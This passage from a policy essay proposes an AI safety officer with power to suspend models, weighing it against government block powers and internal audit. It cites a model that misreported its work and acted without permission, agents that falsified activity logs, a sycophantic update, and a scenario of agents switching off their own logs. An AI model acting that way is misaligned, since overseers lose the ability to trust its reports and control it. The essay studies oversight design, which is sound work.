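The supervisor would also need someone inside the lab who knows which of several thousand experiments deserve attention, and the proposal's first step is already a conversation with a named person there. The proposal therefore supports having an internal officer. Supervision could replace the officer's discretionary veto if the supervisor could act within hours, but a failed test should still block a release without waiting for a decision from either of them.

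### A government power to block

Several American proposals would give the government a formal power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act went to committees in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

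Other proposals have the same aim. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI firms. Quartz reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June to let the government block or delay dangerous releases.

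Unlike an internal safety officer, a government can bind every company in its territory at once, which reduces the fear that a cautious lab will lose its place to a domestic rival. But the FRONTIER Act sets a high threshold, defining catastrophic risk roughly as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work and acted without permission, probably wouldn't have met it. Government orders are for emergencies, and most of a safety officer's disputes would be about less serious problems.

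The government would also depend on people with access to the company. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill's summary gives company safety staff no such role, although they would often know sooner. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work a new federal office would have to do, from licensing verifiers to reviewing incident reports. A small office with that workload would need well-prepared warnings.

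A power to block can also be abused. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now approves major releases under a framework it won't publish, so a president could secretly favour one company over another. The ordinary checks on this power are weak. S&P Global reports that Commerce Under Secretary Kessler said the letters used to impose such export restrictions don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

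An internal officer would provide some protection here. If the government claimed that a model was dangerous, a court could compare the claim with what the officer had written before the dispute began. A government power to block therefore works better with an internal officer. That power could replace the officer only in the rare cases extreme enough for an emergency order.

### Stronger internal audit

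The cheapest alternative is to strengthen internal auditors who report to the board. They could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept a record of every failed attempt and answered its safety staff's objections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' commitments to internal audit, and the highest score, Microsoft's, was only 50%.

Auditors usually discover violations after they happen, so they are a poor substitute for an officer who has to act before a launch. But they would be a useful check on that officer, who might be timid, careless or too friendly with the research team.

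ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American AI policy group, combines several of these ideas. Government examiners would supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Further development or deployment would halt until any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate was resolved. Each developer would also have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. The blueprint doesn't say that this officer could trigger the halt, so the officer would have responsibility without matching authority.

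### A model clause

A short clause could supply that authority. The version below is a sketch, and a lawyer would need to define several of its terms.

1. The company must appoint an AI safety officer and a deputy, one of whom is always on call. Neither may hold a research, product or sales job, or own shares in the company.
2. The officer may inspect any model, test result or activity log in its original form, including those for models in internal use, and may order an audit.
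3. Before it tests a model, the company must file its tests and pass marks with a review panel, most of whose members come from outside the company. It may not loosen them later without the panel's consent. If the model fails a test, the company may not release it or extend its internal use until it passes, or until the officer certifies that the test was faulty.
4. If the officer reasonably believes that a model poses a serious danger that no filed test covers, the officer may suspend or restrict its training, release or internal use. The panel must meet within seven days, and only the panel may lift the suspension.
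5. The company must answer the officer's written objections in writing before it acts against them.
6. The company may not dismiss the officer, cut their pay or change their duties unless its independent directors have heard the officer and agreed. It must pay a dismissed officer for two years, except after serious misconduct.
7. The officer may contact the regulator at any time, and must report every failed test and every suspension within 24 hours. An officer who hides a danger, or knowingly releases a model that has failed a filed test, is personally liable. An officer who makes an honest mistake is not.

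The ban on shares would be unpopular at companies that pay staff largely in shares and would make the job harder to fill, though a company could offer a higher salary instead. An officer whose savings depend on the next launch is less independent than a QPPV, who may have no stake in the company beyond a salary.

### A failed test before a public release

Suppose a company has filed a test that its new model passes only if it gives useful help with a dangerous biology task in at most 1 of 200 attempts. On Wednesday, the model gives useful help in 9 of the 200. The launch is on Friday, and the chief executive thinks the test questions were unrealistic.

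The failed result blocks the launch without any action by the officer, so there is no signature to ask for and no reason to look for a more obliging colleague. The chief executive can still pursue the objection. If the questions were faulty, for instance because a typing error turned a dangerous request into a harmless one, the officer can say so in writing, and the regulator can compare the explanation with the failed result. If the questions were merely harder than those customers are likely to ask, the company would have to ask the panel to change the test.

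The quickest solution is probably to improve the model's safeguards and test it again. The officer should then see every attempt, because a company can pass by luck. A model that truly helps 2% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing a single run of this test. If the company ran the test ten times and counted only the best result, the chance would rise to about 61%.

Staff who already use the model can keep using it, since the clause only stops the company from extending its use. This seems reasonable when the danger comes mainly from malicious customers. The officer could also restrict internal use if employees seemed to pose a danger too.

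The clause would not have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the testers had no failed test or serious danger to point to. The officer could have demanded a written answer to the testers' doubts, but the company could still have launched the update that day.

### A danger inside the company

Suppose 2,000 agents are using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. On Saturday night, a monitor flags that several of them have found a way to switch off their activity logs. No filed test covers this. No customer has access to the model, and the company has no plans to release it.

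A veto over releases would be useless here, but the clause lets the deputy on call suspend the model's use at once. They might instead restrict it, for example by cutting off the agents' network access, especially if the company's security monitors run on the same model and would stop working if it were suspended. The deputy should also secure the original records. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in the 2026 incident, so the agents' account of the weekend may be worthless.

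The chief executive will object that the agents are halfway through an expensive experiment and that rivals are only months behind. The panel has to hear the objection within seven days. If the cause is an ordinary software fault, the panel lifts the suspension and the company has lost a few days of research. If the agents caused the problem deliberately, the company has learned this before giving the model more work. The regulator knows about the suspension by Sunday night, and the chief executive can't end it alone.

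The clause does less to shorten the delay before anyone acts. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The public account doesn't explain the delay. If the reviewer was waiting for permission, an officer on call could have saved most of that time. If the reviewer was trying to understand what had happened, authority alone wouldn't have helped much, but a rule to stop the run before investigating might have.

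The clause also fails if the flag never reaches a person. At Anthropic's reported rate, people review about one flag in 2,000. The officer's right to order audits therefore matters a good deal, because audits with planted faults would show how often a warning like Saturday's gets lost.

### What a company could do without a law

A company could adopt most of the clause by changing its safety framework and the officer's contract. It could appoint the officer, open its logs, file its tests in advance, promise written answers and let its independent directors decide whether to dismiss the officer. It could also contract with outsiders to sit on the panel. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, already has sections on defining responsibilities and allocating resources, and such terms would fit there.

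Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies start by publishing a map of who holds each power and who can override it. They point out that this reveals nothing about a company's technology and doesn't require it to slow down. They also want companies to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. A company with the clause could rehearse a suspension on a quiet weekend and publish how long it took.

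A company can repeal a voluntary clause. SB 53 fines developers for breaking their published frameworks, but a developer could avoid the fine by rewriting its framework first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change, so dropping the clause would be public but still lawful. The best voluntary safeguard is to give someone other than the chief executive control over changes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hold that power.

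Some parts need a statute:

- making it unlawful to release a model that has failed a filed test
- preventing the company from weakening or abolishing the officer's powers
- giving the officer a regulator who must respond to a warning
- penalising an officer who hides a danger
- imposing the same rules on every competitor.

Congress could add the officer's powers to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would already require large developers to explain how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Lawmakers would need to be careful with state law, because the bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its summary names SB 53 as one of the laws it targets. If the bill also removed SB 53's whistleblower protections and Congress didn't replace them, a safety officer who gained the power to report to a regulator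 would have less legal protection for doing so.
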